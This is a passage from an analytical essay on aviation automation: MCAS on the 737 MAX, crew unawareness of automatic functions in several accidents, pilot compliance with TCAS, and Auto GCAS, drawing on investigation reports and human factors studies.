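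Secrecy about MCAS only partly explains what happened. The KNKT, whose nine contributing factors appear in *Lion Air Flight 610* (Molloy, 2019), concluded that the lack of guidance on MCAS made it harder for crews to respond properly. But the system's design explains more. If one faulty sensor had not been able to move the stabiliser repeatedly, all three crews would have had false warnings but no uncommanded dive, whatever they knew about MCAS.

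### The three-second assumption

Boeing relied on pilots as the defence against an MCAS failure. Creedy reports that Boeing assumed a crew would respond to the unwanted nose-down movement within three seconds. At 0.27° a second, the stabiliser would have moved only about 0.8° by then.

The captains first used their trim switches 11 seconds after MCAS activated on flight 610 and 14 seconds after it activated on flight 302. On both flights, the first activation had already finished by then. Measuring response time this way is a little unfair to Boeing, because pulling on the column is also a response, and the captain of flight 302 was pulling hard by the end of the first activation. But pulling didn't stop MCAS. The size of the response also mattered, as the first burst of trim on flight 302 recovered 0.2 of the 2.5 units the captain had lost.

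The KNKT found that the assumptions about crew response were wrong, although they followed industry guidelines. It also found that these assumptions led to the use of a single sensor, which seemed sufficient if pilots could be trusted to correct a failure quickly and limit the harm. According to the KNKT, the designers had not fully reviewed the other effects that a false angle-of-attack reading would have in the cockpit.

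This omission was serious because no crew faced MCAS as an isolated fault. When the nose first went down, the stick shaker had already been active for about two minutes on flight 610 and for more than a minute on flight 302. The pilots also had conflicting airspeed readings and were talking to controllers. A pilot in a simulator who is waiting for the trim to move might react in three seconds, but that is weak evidence of how quickly a crew would react while working out whether they are about to stall.

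Boeing designed the system on the assumption that pilots would detect, diagnose and respond to a failure within three seconds. Pilots didn't know about this assumption, and airlines could hardly train them to meet it because the system wasn't in the manual.

### Crews, airlines and mechanics

Some experts emphasise the pilots' actions more. Roger Cox, a former airline pilot and retired NTSB investigator, told Fortune (2018) that he wanted to know why one Lion Air crew had coped with the fault and the next had not. The crew of flight 610 had kept the aircraft under control for about 10 minutes, and a decades-old procedure would have stopped the trim motor. Code7700's *Case Study Lion Air 610*, an analysis on a website for pilots, stresses crew errors and the airline's training, though it also criticises the reliance on one sensor.

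The KNKT's list of contributing factors, as reproduced by the Bureau of Aircraft Accidents Archives, includes the crew's poor manual flying, checklist use and communication. Instructors had noticed all three weaknesses earlier in training. For example, after the captain first asked for the unreliable-airspeed procedure, the first officer took three minutes and 40 seconds to find the checklist and start reading it.

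In the crew's defence, pilots expect runaway trim to be continuous, whereas MCAS stopped whenever the captain trimmed, then started again. The loudest and most persistent alerts indicated an airspeed problem, so it was reasonable to start with the unreliable-airspeed checklist, but less reasonable to continue with it through 21 MCAS activations.

Investigators have disagreed about the Ethiopian accident. Ethiopia's final report, as quoted in AeroInside's *Ethiopian B38M near Bishoftu on Mar 10th 2019, impacted terrain after departure*, names MCAS alone as the probable cause, citing its "unrecoverable" activation. The French and American agencies then published separate comments, a step that the flight-tracking service Flightradar24 calls "highly unusual". The NTSB (2022) explained that Ethiopia had left the agency's comments out of the report, and said that the investigation had paid too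 little attention to human performance. The NTSB (2023) repeated this complaint in a second set of objections.

"Unrecoverable" seems too strong. The trim switches worked whenever the motor had power, and the crew of flight 610 had used them successfully for minutes. The FAA pointed out in its directive that pilots could use electric trim to relieve the force on the column before operating the cut-out switches. The Ethiopian crew could have kept trimming longer before cutting off the motor, and they could have reduced thrust. But they would have had to get the order right within seconds, during several other alarms, while pulling with about 90 pounds of force. The procedure left very little room for error because it fails if the crew cuts off the motor too early.

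Maintenance explains much of the Lion Air accident. The replacement sensor was miscalibrated, and mechanics fitted it without catching the error. The crew of the previous flight, 043, did not report the stick shaker or their use of the cut-out switches, so the engineers in Jakarta and the next pilots lacked the most important facts. With a full report, the aircraft might well have stayed on the ground. Fortune quotes Cox asking whether that crew had made an appropriate write-up, and the KNKT essentially concluded that they had not.

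The sensor on the Ethiopian aircraft failed for a different reason. The Ethiopian investigators suspected an electrical fault, while the NTSB thought a bird had most likely struck the sensor. Birds, bad wiring and careless calibration will still disable sensors occasionally, so an aircraft has to survive the loss of one. Better maintenance would have prevented the Lion Air crash, but other crews would still have been exposed to the design flaw.

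### The redesign

Regulators grounded the 737 MAX worldwide for about 20 months. Boeing made three changes to MCAS. The system now compares both angle-of-attack sensors and activates only if they agree. It responds only once to a false angle, instead of starting again after each correction. Its commands are also limited, so a pilot can always overcome them by pulling on the column.

Boeing also added information about MCAS to its manuals and training. It changed the "AOA DISAGREE" checklist, which now sends pilots to the procedure for unreliable airspeed.

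Comparing the sensors would have kept MCAS off on all three flights, since the two readings differed by at least 21°. The crews would still have faced the stick shaker and false speed readings, so the new training matters even when MCAS stays off. With only two sensors, the computer can't determine which one is wrong, so it disables MCAS when they disagree. This is sensible because pilots rarely need MCAS.

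The comparison offers no protection if both sensors are wrong in the same way, as happened when two of three sensors froze on Lufthansa 1829. MCAS could then still push the nose down on false data, but with the other two changes it would do so only once, and the pilot could hold the nose up with the column. Boeing says its changes will prevent the conditions of the Lion Air accident "from ever happening again". The claim looks reasonable for that fault, mainly because a crew no longer has to recognise the problem within seconds to survive it.

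## Whether unnoticed automation leads to worse outcomes

Accident reports are a poor way to test whether automation is most dangerous when pilots don't know what it is doing, although the idea is plausible and partly right. Many people have been persuaded of it by accidents in which an aircraft slowed down or descended too steeply while the crew believed the automation was doing what they had asked. By contrast, the pilots of the two 737 MAX aircraft that crashed knew within seconds that something was forcing the nose down.

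### Four things a crew may not know

A crew that is fully aware of an automatic function knows that it exists, which mode it is in, what its target is and whether its inputs are reliable. A crew can be unaware of any one of these.

| What the crew doesn't know | Example |
|---|---|
| That the function exists | MCAS, on both Lion Air flights |
| Which mode is active | Asiana 214, San Francisco, 2013 |
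| What the automation is aiming at | Air Inter's A320, near Strasbourg, 1992 |
| That its inputs are wrong | Turkish Airlines 1951, Amsterdam, 2009 |

Pilots can learn from a manual that a function exists, and a clearer display can show its mode and target. False inputs are harder to deal with, because a plausible false reading looks just like a true one unless the aircraft compares it with another source.

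### Asiana 214: the wrong mode

On 6 July 2013, an Asiana Boeing 777 with 291 passengers was approaching San Francisco too high, in good visibility. According to the NTSB's *Descent Below Visual Glidepath and Impact With Seawall, Asiana Airlines Flight 214* (2014), the pilot flying selected an autopilot mode that he expected to steepen the descent. The aircraft was below the altitude set on the panel, so the autopilot began to climb instead. He disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers back to idle. This put the autothrottle into HOLD mode, in which it does not control speed.

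None of the three pilots watching the approach noticed the change. At 500 feet, the speed had just fallen to the correct 137 knots and was still dropping. The engines were idling, and the aircraft was descending at about 1,200 feet a minute instead of the required 700 or so. Asiana's procedures called for a go-around at that point. The crew realised at about 200 feet that they were low and slow. According to the NTSB's presentation of its findings, the pilot monitoring said "speed" at 90 feet and 110 knots and added thrust. By then the aircraft could no longer climb away. It struck a seawall, and three passengers died.

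At 1,200 feet a minute, descending from 500 to 200 feet takes 15 seconds, and from 200 to 90 feet another five or six. The crew therefore already knew about the problem when they lost the last few seconds. The NTSB lists the late go-around as part of the probable cause, separately from poor monitoring of airspeed.

Reading the word HOLD probably would not have helped either. The pilot flying misunderstood how the autopilot and autothrottle shared control of the speed, so he might have seen the label without recognizing the danger. The autothrottle would have gone back to holding 137 knots if both pilots' flight directors had been off at the same moment, but the crew switched off only one at a time. The 777's manuals did not mention this connection between the flight directors and the autothrottle.

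### Strasbourg: the wrong target

Pilots of the early A320 used the same knob to set a descent as either an angle or a rate. On 20 January 1992, an Air Inter A320 descended into a mountain near Strasbourg at night, killing 87 of the 96 people on board. According to *Automation in Aviation* (Gawron, 2019), a review of accidents for MITRE, the evidence suggests that the crew had accidentally selected a descent of 3,300 feet a minute instead of an angle of 3.3 degrees. The panel showed the rate as "33" and the angle as "3.3".

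The difference is large. An aircraft with a ground speed of 150 knots covers about 15,200 feet a minute, so on a 3.3-degree path it loses

15,200 × tan 3.3° ≈ 880 feet a minute.

The automation accurately followed a target that the crew did not know they had set. At 3,300 feet a minute, the aircraft would descend nearly four times as fast as the crew intended, losing 3,000 feet in 55 seconds instead of nearly three and a half minutes.

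Crews had made the same mistake before. In July 1988, the crew of an A320 approaching Gatwick wanted a three-degree descent path but had the aircraft in vertical speed mode, and it almost landed three miles short. In June 1990, a pilot approaching San Diego set 3,000 feet a minute instead of 3.0 degrees. The crew caught the error only after the aircraft had descended well below its minimum altitude.

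These three flights are roughly comparable because all three crews were unaware of the target at first, but the results ranged from an embarrassing approach to 87 deaths. At Strasbourg, where the 87 people died, the ground was mountainous, the crew could not see it, and the aircraft had no ground proximity warning system. The severity of the outcome depended on the terrain and the remaining defences as well as on what the crew knew.

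### Turkish Airlines 1951: the wrong input

On 25 February 2009, a Turkish Airlines 737-800 with 135 people on board stalled on its approach to Amsterdam and crashed in a field, killing nine, including all three pilots. The Dutch Safety Board's *Crashed during approach, Boeing 737-800, near Amsterdam Schiphol Airport, 25 February 2009* (2010) traces the accident to the left of the aircraft's two radio altimeters, which measure height above the ground. It showed −8 feet while the aircraft was still high in the air.

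The autothrottle normally took its height from the left altimeter, even if the crew were using the right autopilot. When the aircraft was below 27 feet with its flaps extended, the autothrottle could enter a mode called "retard flare", which closes the throttles for touchdown. It could not enter this mode while the autopilot was holding an altitude. When the crew selected a descent at 2,000 feet, the autopilot left altitude hold, and the autothrottle closed the throttles as if the aircraft were about to land.

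The right autopilot had a correct height reading and kept following the glide path, the sloping radio beam that leads to the runway. As the speed fell, the autopilot raised the nose further to stay on the beam. *Report of the Flight Crew Human Factors Investigation* (Dekker, 2009), written for the Dutch board, describes one part of the automation as landing while the other was flying.

The crew knew that an altimeter was faulty. The captain had mentioned it after a false landing-gear warning, and the safety pilot, a third pilot observing this training flight, mentioned it again during the approach. But they did not know that the autothrottle was using it, and nothing in the 737's pilot manuals or training would have told them. Dekker thinks they may have believed that choosing the right-hand autopilot had isolated the fault. Knowing that a sensor is wrong is of limited use if the crew doesn't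 know which functions depend on it.

Controllers had also turned the aircraft onto its approach so close to the runway that it was above the glide path. It had to descend and slow down at the same time, so the crew wanted idle thrust.

| Time relative to the stall warning | Event |
|---|---|
| 100 seconds before | The crew start the descent from 2,000 feet; the throttles close and the label "RETARD" appears |
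| 37 seconds before | At 900 feet, the crew select landing flaps; the engines should soon need more thrust but stay at idle |
| 24 seconds before | At 750 feet, the speed falls below the selected 144 knots |
| 9 seconds before | The box around the airspeed turns amber and flashes |
| 0 | At 460 feet and 107 knots, the stick shaker starts |
| 9 seconds after | At about 350 feet, with the aircraft already stalled, a pilot pushes the thrust levers fully forward |

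The stick shaker started 100 seconds after the throttles closed, so *t*(detect) in the time budget for escalation was 100 seconds. The board concluded that the aircraft would have kept flying if the crew had immediately applied full thrust and lowered the nose. Nine seconds later it was too late, so the deadline for full thrust fell between 100 and 109 seconds.

Hesitation explains only part of those nine seconds. The first officer pushed the levers about halfway forward almost at once. The captain then took control, and the autothrottle, which was still on, pulled the levers back to idle. One of the pilots switched the autothrottle off three seconds after the warning began, but another six seconds passed before anyone pushed the levers forward again.

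Slightly more awareness might have been enough. If a pilot had reacted when the airspeed box began to flash, the same slow recovery would have produced full thrust at about the time the stick shaker started. The crew might also have handled the levers better without an alarm and a sudden change of control.

Still, for about 75 of those 100 seconds the aircraft was doing what the crew wanted, so it would be unfair to say that they missed an obvious problem the whole time. The mode label read "RETARD" when it should have read "MCP SPD", but the 737 has two modes labelled "RETARD", and one of them is normal in a descent. Dekker argues that the crew then had to notice a "non-event", thrust levers that failed to move. They had about 24 seconds to do so while completing the landing checklist.

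### Air France 447: a handover that the crew noticed

The Air France A330 that crashed in 2009 is close to the opposite case, because the aircraft alerted both pilots when the automation stopped flying. When ice blocked the airspeed probes, the autopilot disconnected with an audible warning, and the pilot flying immediately said that he had the controls. The other pilot read out the message that the aircraft was in alternate law.

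According to the BEA's final report, the pilot flying then pulled the nose up. The aircraft climbed from 35,000 to nearly 38,000 feet and lost speed, and a stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds. The airspeed readings were valid again after about a minute. But the crew never identified the stall, and the aircraft hit the sea four minutes and 23 seconds after the autopilot disconnected. All 228 people on board died.

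This crew had more than twice as long as the crew of Turkish 1951 and noticed almost immediately that the automation had disengaged, but they had trouble understanding what the aircraft was doing.

One automatic function did mislead the pilots. The computers treated the angle of attack as invalid when the measured speed fell below 60 knots, which silenced the stall warning even though the aircraft was deeply stalled. When the pilot lowered the nose, the speed rose and the warning came back, so the correct action seemed to set off the alarm. The pilots knew that the autopilot was off but probably did not know why the warning was silent, so even this case cannot be clearly classed as noticed or unnoticed automation.

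### Why supervisors miss errors

Experiments can show why crews overlook such things. In *Pilots' Monitoring Strategies and Performance on Automated Flight Decks* (2007), Sarter, Mumaw and Wickens tracked the eyes of 20 experienced 747-400 pilots during a one-hour simulator flight that included several awkward automation events. The pilots looked at basic information such as speed and altitude far more than at the mode labels. They often failed to check a mode they had selected or to notice one that changed automatically. Sometimes they looked at a label but did not work out what it meant for the aircraft, similar to the misunderstanding on Asiana 214.

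It is reasonable for a pilot to concentrate on speed and altitude, since those instruments show whether the aircraft is safe now. The labels give earlier notice of what it will do next. On Turkish 1951, the speed looked normal until 24 seconds before the stall warning, while the wrong label was visible for the whole 100 seconds.

In *Thoughts in Flight* (2014), Casner and Schooler interrupted 18 airline pilots in a 747-400 simulator to ask what they were thinking about. With more automation in use, the pilots thought less about the immediate task (27% of their thoughts, against 50%) and more about matters such as planning ahead (56%, against 29%). Automation freed their attention, and they used most of it well. But when the flight was going to plan, 21% of their thoughts had nothing to do with it, compared with 7% when it was going badly.

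The pattern is sensible when trouble is visible, but it is a weakness when the automation fails without obvious signs, because the flight still seems to be going to plan.

In *Vigilance Impossible* (2015), the same two researchers watched airline pilots carry out routine monitoring. The pilots did not get worse at it over time, although laboratory studies usually find that people get worse at watching a display the longer they do it. They missed things when other tasks interrupted them, and their minds wandered when nothing did. Interruption fits Turkish 1951 better than mind-wandering does. In the last 40 seconds before the stall warning, the crew selected flaps, moved the speed-brake lever in and out several times, read a checklist and dealt with a message from the cabin.

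The Flight Safety Foundation's guide to monitoring adds that pilots get little feedback when their monitoring lapses. When a pilot doesn't check a mode label, the mode is nearly always right anyway. Over thousands of flights, pilots can get into the habit of not checking, and they see the consequences only when a rare failure occurs.

Noticing a fault also helps less if the pilot has lost the skill to deal with it. In *Flying the Needles* (2016), Haslbeck and Hoermann had 126 airline pilots fly an approach by hand in simulators, without the usual guidance. Long-haul pilots, who make far fewer landings, flew less accurately than short-haul pilots. The study compared existing groups, so differences in age or career could explain some of the gap.

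In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Casner, Geven and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a 747-400 simulator with varying amounts of automation. The pilots' hand flying and instrument scanning were mostly intact, even among those who said they rarely practised. They had more trouble keeping track of their position without a map display, deciding what to do next and recognising failed instruments. If these results are typical, practising landings by hand will not restore the skills that matter most when the automation fails in an unfamiliar way.

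Practice may have affected the recovery on Turkish 1951. The Dutch Safety Board suggests that the first officer reacted quickly to the stick shaker because he had recently trained for it while qualifying on the 737. The captain had far more experience of the aircraft, but the rules did not require him to practise the response again in his regular training.

### What happens when more automation fails

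Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues (2014) combined the results of 18 experiments in *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation*. They ranked each system by its degree of automation, which rises as a system moves from gathering information to analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. With more automation, people performed better and generally had less work while the system was functioning, but they were less aware of the situation, and they performed worse when the system failed. These losses were most likely when the system selected actions as well as analysing information.

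The analysis summarised the effects by statistical significance, so it shows their direction and a likely boundary, but not how many more seconds a pilot would need. Many of the experiments it covered used simplified laboratory tasks.

Researchers disagree about whether the result carries over to experts in realistic settings. In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2020), Jamieson and Skraaning studied licensed operators in a nuclear power plant simulator and did not find the expected trade-off. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues replied that the study had not properly tested what happens when automation fails. Both positions have some merit. Professionals have training, colleagues and alarms that laboratory participants lack, but a study can show how they cope with an automation failure only if it includes one.

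These experiments have a clear advantage over accident reports because the researchers decide how much automation people use and when it fails, so they can compare people facing the same failure. But they measure errors and reaction times, not crashes.

### From unawareness to severity

The claim that outcomes become more severe when automation acts without the pilots' awareness depends on four steps:

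1. Automation sometimes does something harmful that the crew don't notice.
2. A crew that doesn't notice intervenes later, or not at all.
3. The delay makes the outcome worse.
4. A crew that did notice would have taken the right action.

The accidents and the eye-tracking study leave little doubt about the first step.

The second usually holds, but a crew can escape a fault without knowing about it. Turkish Airlines required a go-around if the approach was not stabilised at 1,000 feet in poor visibility, and the Dutch Safety Board considered this approach unstabilised because the crew had not finished the landing checklist. If they had followed the rule, they would have applied thrust for an unrelated reason and flown away without learning of the altimeter fault. Asiana's rule at 500 feet would have worked the same way. A rule that makes crews abandon unstabilised approaches protects them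 against undiagnosed faults, although the cockpit observers found that crews rarely follow it.

Whether a delayed response makes things worse depends on how much time the crew has left to recover. In 1985, a China Airlines 747 lost power on one engine, and the autopilot compensated until it reached the limit of its control. When the captain disengaged it, the aircraft went into a high-speed dive, but the crew recovered. Gawron notes that the autopilot had masked the approaching loss of control. The 747 was high enough to recover, whereas Turkish 1951 was at 460 feet when its crew reacted.

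The 747 case also shows that while the crew are unaware, they may be losing time and the automation may be putting the aircraft into a worse condition for them to take over. On Turkish 1951, the autopilot had been trimming the nose up as the speed fell, so the pilots took over an aircraft that was both slow and badly trimmed.

The fourth step, from awareness to a better outcome, is the weakest. The crew of Air France 447 knew that they were flying by hand but pulled the nose up when they needed to lower it. The crew of Asiana 214 took several seconds to respond after noticing their low speed. The pilots of Ethiopian Airlines 302 identified the right switches but still crashed. Awareness gives a crew the chance to act, but how much that helps depends on their skill and the state of the aircraft.

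### Measuring awareness without looking at the outcome

To test the whole claim, researchers would need to know what each crew was aware of before anything bad happened, and then compare outcomes. No public collection of airline incidents appears to record what crews were aware of beforehand. Analysts infer it afterwards from what pilots say or what they failed to do.

Pilots' reports are especially weak evidence on this question. A 1996 study by an FAA human factors team, which Gawron summarises, identified a lack of mode awareness in only 6% of reports, compared with 28% for incorrect settings. The team suggested that the figure was low because it is hard for people to report what they are not aware of. But when a crew never notices a mode error and it proves fatal, investigators write a long official report, and this difference in reporting alone would make unawareness look more dangerous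 than it is.

Hindsight adds to the problem, because an investigator who knows that an aircraft stalled will look for the moment when the crew should have noticed, and will nearly always find one. The same lapse on a flight that landed safely attracts no attention. Dekker warns that recorded data never fully show why people acted as they did. For instance, silence on a cockpit recording may mean that nobody saw the speed falling, or that somebody saw it and expected it to recover.

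The two Dutch reports disagree in this way about the same flight. The Dutch Safety Board describes a crew preparing for landing under pressure, while Dekker finds no persuasive basis for calling the approach rushed. Since specialists with a cockpit recording disagreed about that, a researcher working from a short written report can hardly be sure what a pilot was aware of.

Some studies also choose cases in a way that favours their conclusion. *Human-Machine Interaction in Avionic Systems Automation* (Aydoğdu, 2025) began with accidents from 1972 to 2024 and excluded those caused by mechanical failure or the environment. It then selected Asiana 214, partly because the accident was directly related to dependence on automation and loss of situational awareness, and concluded that both had been critical. Aydoğdu does not claim that the result generalises, but if a review counted many such studies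 as separate evidence, its findings would mostly reflect how researchers choose their cases.

Hörhager's thesis checked whether readers agreed with each other, but agreement does not remove hindsight bias if they all know how the event ended. A better method would be to show readers the events only up to a certain point, without the outcome, and ask them what the crew probably knew.

### Are silent faults simply harder?

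Even with a perfect measure of awareness, it would be difficult to isolate the effect of not noticing a fault. The faults that crews miss may also be hard to fix, because they develop near the ground, involve several systems or have no checklist. Some of the harm would then happen even if the crew noticed.

In an example with invented numbers, half of the hard faults and a tenth of the easy ones end in harm, whether or not the crew notices them. Crews notice 20 of 100 hard faults and 90 of 100 easy ones.

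| | Noticed | Harmed | Unnoticed | Harmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard faults | 20 | 10 | 80 | 40 |
| Easy faults | 90 | 9 | 10 | 1 |
| All faults | 110 | 19 (17%) | 90 | 41 (46%) |

In the totals, harm is nearly three times as common among the unaware crews, entirely because they faced a different mix of faults.

Comparing flights with the same fault avoids this problem, and the Turkish aircraft comes closest to allowing such a comparison. Data from its previous ten months showed 148 false radio heights in 1,143 flights. The flight recorder held data from the accident flight and the nine before it. On two of those nine, the autothrottle had also entered the landing mode early. Both flights landed safely, and neither crew recorded the problem in the aircraft's log.

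False height readings without a failure warning were common and almost always harmless. Boeing estimated that 456 occurred across the worldwide fleet in 2008, but it received only 15 reports that year of a false height affecting the automatic flight system. Two of those involved the early landing mode.

The two earlier flights offer some support for a causal link. An aircraft can't stay on the glide path at idle thrust for long without losing speed, so unless the false reading corrected itself, those crews must have intervened before the aircraft stalled. The same fault on the same aircraft was harmless when the crew responded in time. But the comparison is loose, since the height, the workload and the position above the glide path may all have differed, and nobody measured when the earlier crews noticed.

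Boeing had relied on crews to notice the fault. In 2004, its safety board reviewed two earlier cases, at 2,100 and 1,200 feet. After statistical analysis and simulator tests, the board decided there was no safety problem, partly because pilots had enough warnings to step in. That was true for most flights, but the board was treating a typical response as one the design could depend on, as Boeing later did when it assumed pilots would react to an MCAS fault within three seconds.

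### How much of the link is causal

Not noticing a fault probably makes the outcome worse in itself in one situation, where the fault develops slowly enough for the crew to stop it but the aircraft is so low that it will run out of height or speed before they would normally find out. Turkish 1951 fits this closely, because noticing nine seconds earlier might well have saved the aircraft. Asiana 214 and the A320 near Strasbourg fit less closely, since the Asiana crew also acted late and the outcome at Strasbourg depended heavily on the terrain.

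Outside that situation, noticing what the automation is doing matters less. On Qantas 72, the nose dropped too quickly for even a more alert captain to have prevented it. At cruising altitude, a crew can often overlook a wrong mode for minutes without harm. The crew of Air France 447 knew that the automation had disconnected, but this did not help them recognise the stall.

The accident record can't show how much unnoticed automation worsens outcomes across all flights, and it almost certainly exaggerates the effect. The experiments make a causal link more credible by showing that people handle failures worse when a machine has been choosing the actions, but they don't estimate the resulting risk of accidents.

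Adding a warning would be a more direct test, because it changes what the crew know without changing the fault. After Turkish 1951, the Dutch Safety Board asked Boeing and the regulators to assess an audible low-speed warning and to require it if it proved effective. The 777 that crashed at San Francisco had a low-airspeed alert, but Boeing had designed it for cruise. The NTSB concluded that an alert for the approach may also need to account for height and engine response time. Researchers could randomly assign crews to fly with or without such an alert, give them all the same fault, and compare the lowest speed each crew reached. This would measure the effect of awareness without waiting for more accidents.

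## When automation was right and pilots were mistaken or unable to act

Letting pilots override a machine adds safety only if they are usually right when they disagree with it and can act in time. Both conditions can fail when an aircraft is about to hit something, because the pilots have seconds to respond, often can't see the danger, and are sometimes unconscious.

### Überlingen

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft and a Tupolev Tu-154 passenger aircraft were flying at 36,000 feet on crossing paths near Überlingen, in southern Germany. Both carried TCAS, a traffic collision avoidance system that queries the transponders of nearby aircraft by radio and uses the replies to estimate their height, distance and closing speed. TCAS divides the distance by the closing speed to get a rough estimate of the time left before the aircraft meet. When that time gets short, a voice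 announces "traffic, traffic". If the aircraft keep closing, TCAS issues a "resolution advisory", an order to climb, descend or limit the vertical speed.

When both aircraft have TCAS, their computers coordinate the orders by data link, without input from the pilots or the controller. Each computer works out whether climbing or descending would leave more vertical space between the aircraft. Once one computer has chosen a direction, the other must choose the opposite one. If both choose the same direction at the same moment, a fixed rule based on their transponder addresses makes one of them reverse.

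The coordination worked at Überlingen. The times below follow the accounts by the Bureau of Aircraft Accidents Archives and Learmount, an aviation journalist.

| Seconds before the collision | Event |
|---|---|
| 50 | TCAS announces "traffic, traffic" |
| 43 | The controller tells the Tu-154 crew to descend to 35,000 feet |
| 36 | TCAS orders the Tu-154 to climb and the 757 to descend |
| 34 | The 757 crew switch off the autopilot to follow their order |
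| 29 | The controller repeats his instruction, and the Tu-154 crew continue down |
| 8 | TCAS orders the Tu-154 to climb faster |
| 0 | The aircraft collide at 34,890 feet, killing all 71 people on board |

The Tu-154 crew noticed that their instructions conflicted. On the cockpit recording, one crew member points out the TCAS instruction to climb, and another replies that the controller is guiding them down.

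The controller's instruction was late but could have prevented the collision. The Tu-154 had descended 1,110 feet by the time the aircraft collided, so they would have passed about that far apart if the 757 had stayed level.

| | 757 descends, as TCAS ordered | 757 stays level |
|---|---|---|
| **Tu-154 climbs, as TCAS ordered** | The aircraft move apart | The aircraft move apart |
| **Tu-154 descends, as the controller ordered** | Collision | They pass about 1,100 feet apart |

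Only one of the four combinations was fatal. The Tu-154 crew could not tell which one they were in, because whether their choice was safe depended on an order another crew had received. An experienced pilot's judgement is of little use without knowing about that order, and the controller didn't know about it either.

TCAS only advised the crews on these aircraft, so when the Tu-154 crew followed the controller's instruction instead of the one from TCAS, they were not overriding an automatic action. According to FlightGlobal, the BFU, Germany's accident investigators, stressed that the only procedure after a TCAS order is to follow it. But the BFU also blamed failings in Swiss air traffic control and ambiguous procedures for using TCAS, so it would be unfair to attribute the collision to disobedience alone.

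The rule that pilots must follow TCAS orders is now clear. FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism* reports that Eurocontrol, which coordinates European air traffic, gives these orders precedence over almost everything except avoiding the ground. The Swiss Federal Office of Civil Aviation's *Resolution advisories* (2025) requires pilots to obey them at once, even if a controller has told them to do something else.

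### How often pilots follow the orders

Pilots often don't fly these orders correctly. *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs* (Michalski and Drozdowski, 2022), written for Eurocontrol, uses 12 months of radar data from the busiest part of European airspace, all from before October 2020. The data cover more than nine million flight hours and include 1,256 initial orders, or about one every 7,200 hours. A pilot who flies 700 hours a year would get one roughly every ten years.

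*What's Going On Up There?*, by Drozdowski and Michalski, examined the 1,176 initial orders that lasted at least eight seconds. It found that after eight seconds, crews were correctly following only 38% of them. In another 58%, the crew either did not follow the order or flew in the opposite direction.

These figures are too harsh on the pilots. TCAS designers expect a pilot to take five seconds to react and then to accelerate the aircraft up or down at a quarter of the strength of gravity. A level aircraft that has to descend at 1,500 feet a minute, or 25 feet a second, therefore needs

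5 + 25 / (0.25 × 32.2) ≈ 8.1 seconds.

Even a model pilot would narrowly fail the test if the aircraft had been climbing at 1,500 feet a minute when the order came, because it would still be climbing slightly after eight seconds. Michalski and Drozdowski therefore added a second method that allows for reaction time and the aircraft's initial movement.

Later measurements are fairer, but they still show poor compliance. Drozdowski and Michalski report that compliance was much better after 12 seconds, but that crews still flew almost a third of the orders incorrectly. Compliance was worst for orders to start climbing or descending. FlightGlobal reports that it never exceeded 30% for these, however long the order lasted.

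Pilots seem to underestimate how often crews fail to follow these orders. In the *TCAS RA Survey*, which covered the five years to 2017, about 15% of the pilots who had received an order said they had been involved in a case where the crew did not follow one. This figure isn't directly comparable with the radar study's, because the survey counts pilots and the radar study counts orders. But the gap is consistent with some crews believing they followed an order when they actually responded too slowly or too weakly.

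The radar study did not look into why crews failed to comply. Some may have seen the other aircraft and judged that it was no threat. But on average, pilots who departed from the orders did not improve on them, since the vertical distance between the aircraft generally increased when crews followed the order and decreased when they did not.

### Letting the autopilot fly the order

Airbus responded by automating the manoeuvre. 50 Sky Shades' *Risks from in flight pilot error persist* reports that the company equipped the A380 and A350 to climb or descend automatically after a TCAS order, partly because it worried that pilots would react too slowly or wrongly. When the autopilot is on, these aircraft follow the order unless the crew disconnects the autopilot.

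Airbus' *Safe Handling of TCAS Alerts* describes this function and another meant to prevent alerts. Many alerts occur because an aircraft is climbing or descending quickly towards its assigned altitude, with another aircraft just beyond that altitude. TCAS has no information about the first aircraft's plan to level off. The preventive function slows that aircraft's climb or descent earlier.

Automatic execution should remove most of the five-second reaction time and the risk of a pilot moving the controls the wrong way. It is unclear how much this has helped in service. The Eurocontrol study compared 13 groups of aircraft and found no significant differences between types, but none of the groups consisted of A380s or A350s.

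It would not rule out another collision like Überlingen either, because a crew that trusted the controller more than TCAS could still disconnect the autopilot and descend. But disconnecting it would be a deliberate step, whereas the Tu-154 crew only had to continue the descent they had already begun.

### Pulling up at the last moment

Some fighter aircraft have an Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which is designed to take over and avoid the ground if the pilot is distracted, overloaded or unconscious. According to Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*, flying an undamaged aircraft into the ground accounts for 26% of US Air Force aircraft losses and 75% of F-16 pilot deaths.

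The computer gets the aircraft's position from GPS and has a digital map of the terrain. It continually predicts the path the aircraft would take if it rolled its wings level and pulled up at 5 g, five times the force of gravity. When the prediction shows that this manoeuvre will soon be too late to clear the ground, the computer flies it.

A simplified calculation shows how it can find the last moment. If an aircraft dives at speed *v* and angle θ, needs *t* seconds to roll level and then pulls *n* times the force of gravity, it loses a height of about

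*h* = *v* × sin θ × *t* + *v*² × (1 − cos θ) / ((*n* − 1) × *g*)

Suppose an F-16 is diving at 45 degrees and 250 metres a second, and needs one second to roll level. It would lose about 177 metres of height in the roll and about 467 in the pull-up, so it must start its recovery at least 644 metres (2,100 feet) above the ground. Waiting one second longer would lose another 177 metres. The real system solves the same problem with a far more detailed model of the aircraft.

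Fighter pilots dive towards the ground and fly close to it on purpose, so a system that stepped in early would often interrupt a pilot who was fully in control. Pilots would probably learn to distrust it or turn it off. A pilot who has not begun to pull up by the last moment has almost certainly made a mistake or passed out. But waiting this long leaves very little height if the map or the aircraft's estimated position is wrong.

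The pilot can override the automatic recovery, which matters if the system activates by mistake. The override does not weaken the protection for an unconscious pilot, who cannot use it.

In one such rescue described by Lockheed Martin, a student pilot training with the Arizona Air National Guard lost consciousness during a hard turn, and his F-16 dived towards the ground. The system rolled the aircraft upright and began to pull up. The student regained consciousness during the recovery and pulled harder. He might have woken without the system's help, but probably too late, because it had not intervened until the last safe moment.

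Lockheed Martin credits Auto GCAS with saving 12 F-16s and 13 pilots since it entered service in late 2014. *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, from the US Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL), gives 11 aircraft and 12 pilots. Both counts are undated and may be out of date. Lockheed's account describes an upgrade planned for 2020 as still to come, and Air Education and Training Command's *Airmen work on the life-saving automatic ground collision avoidance system* (2026) shows that the Air Force was still expanding the system this year.

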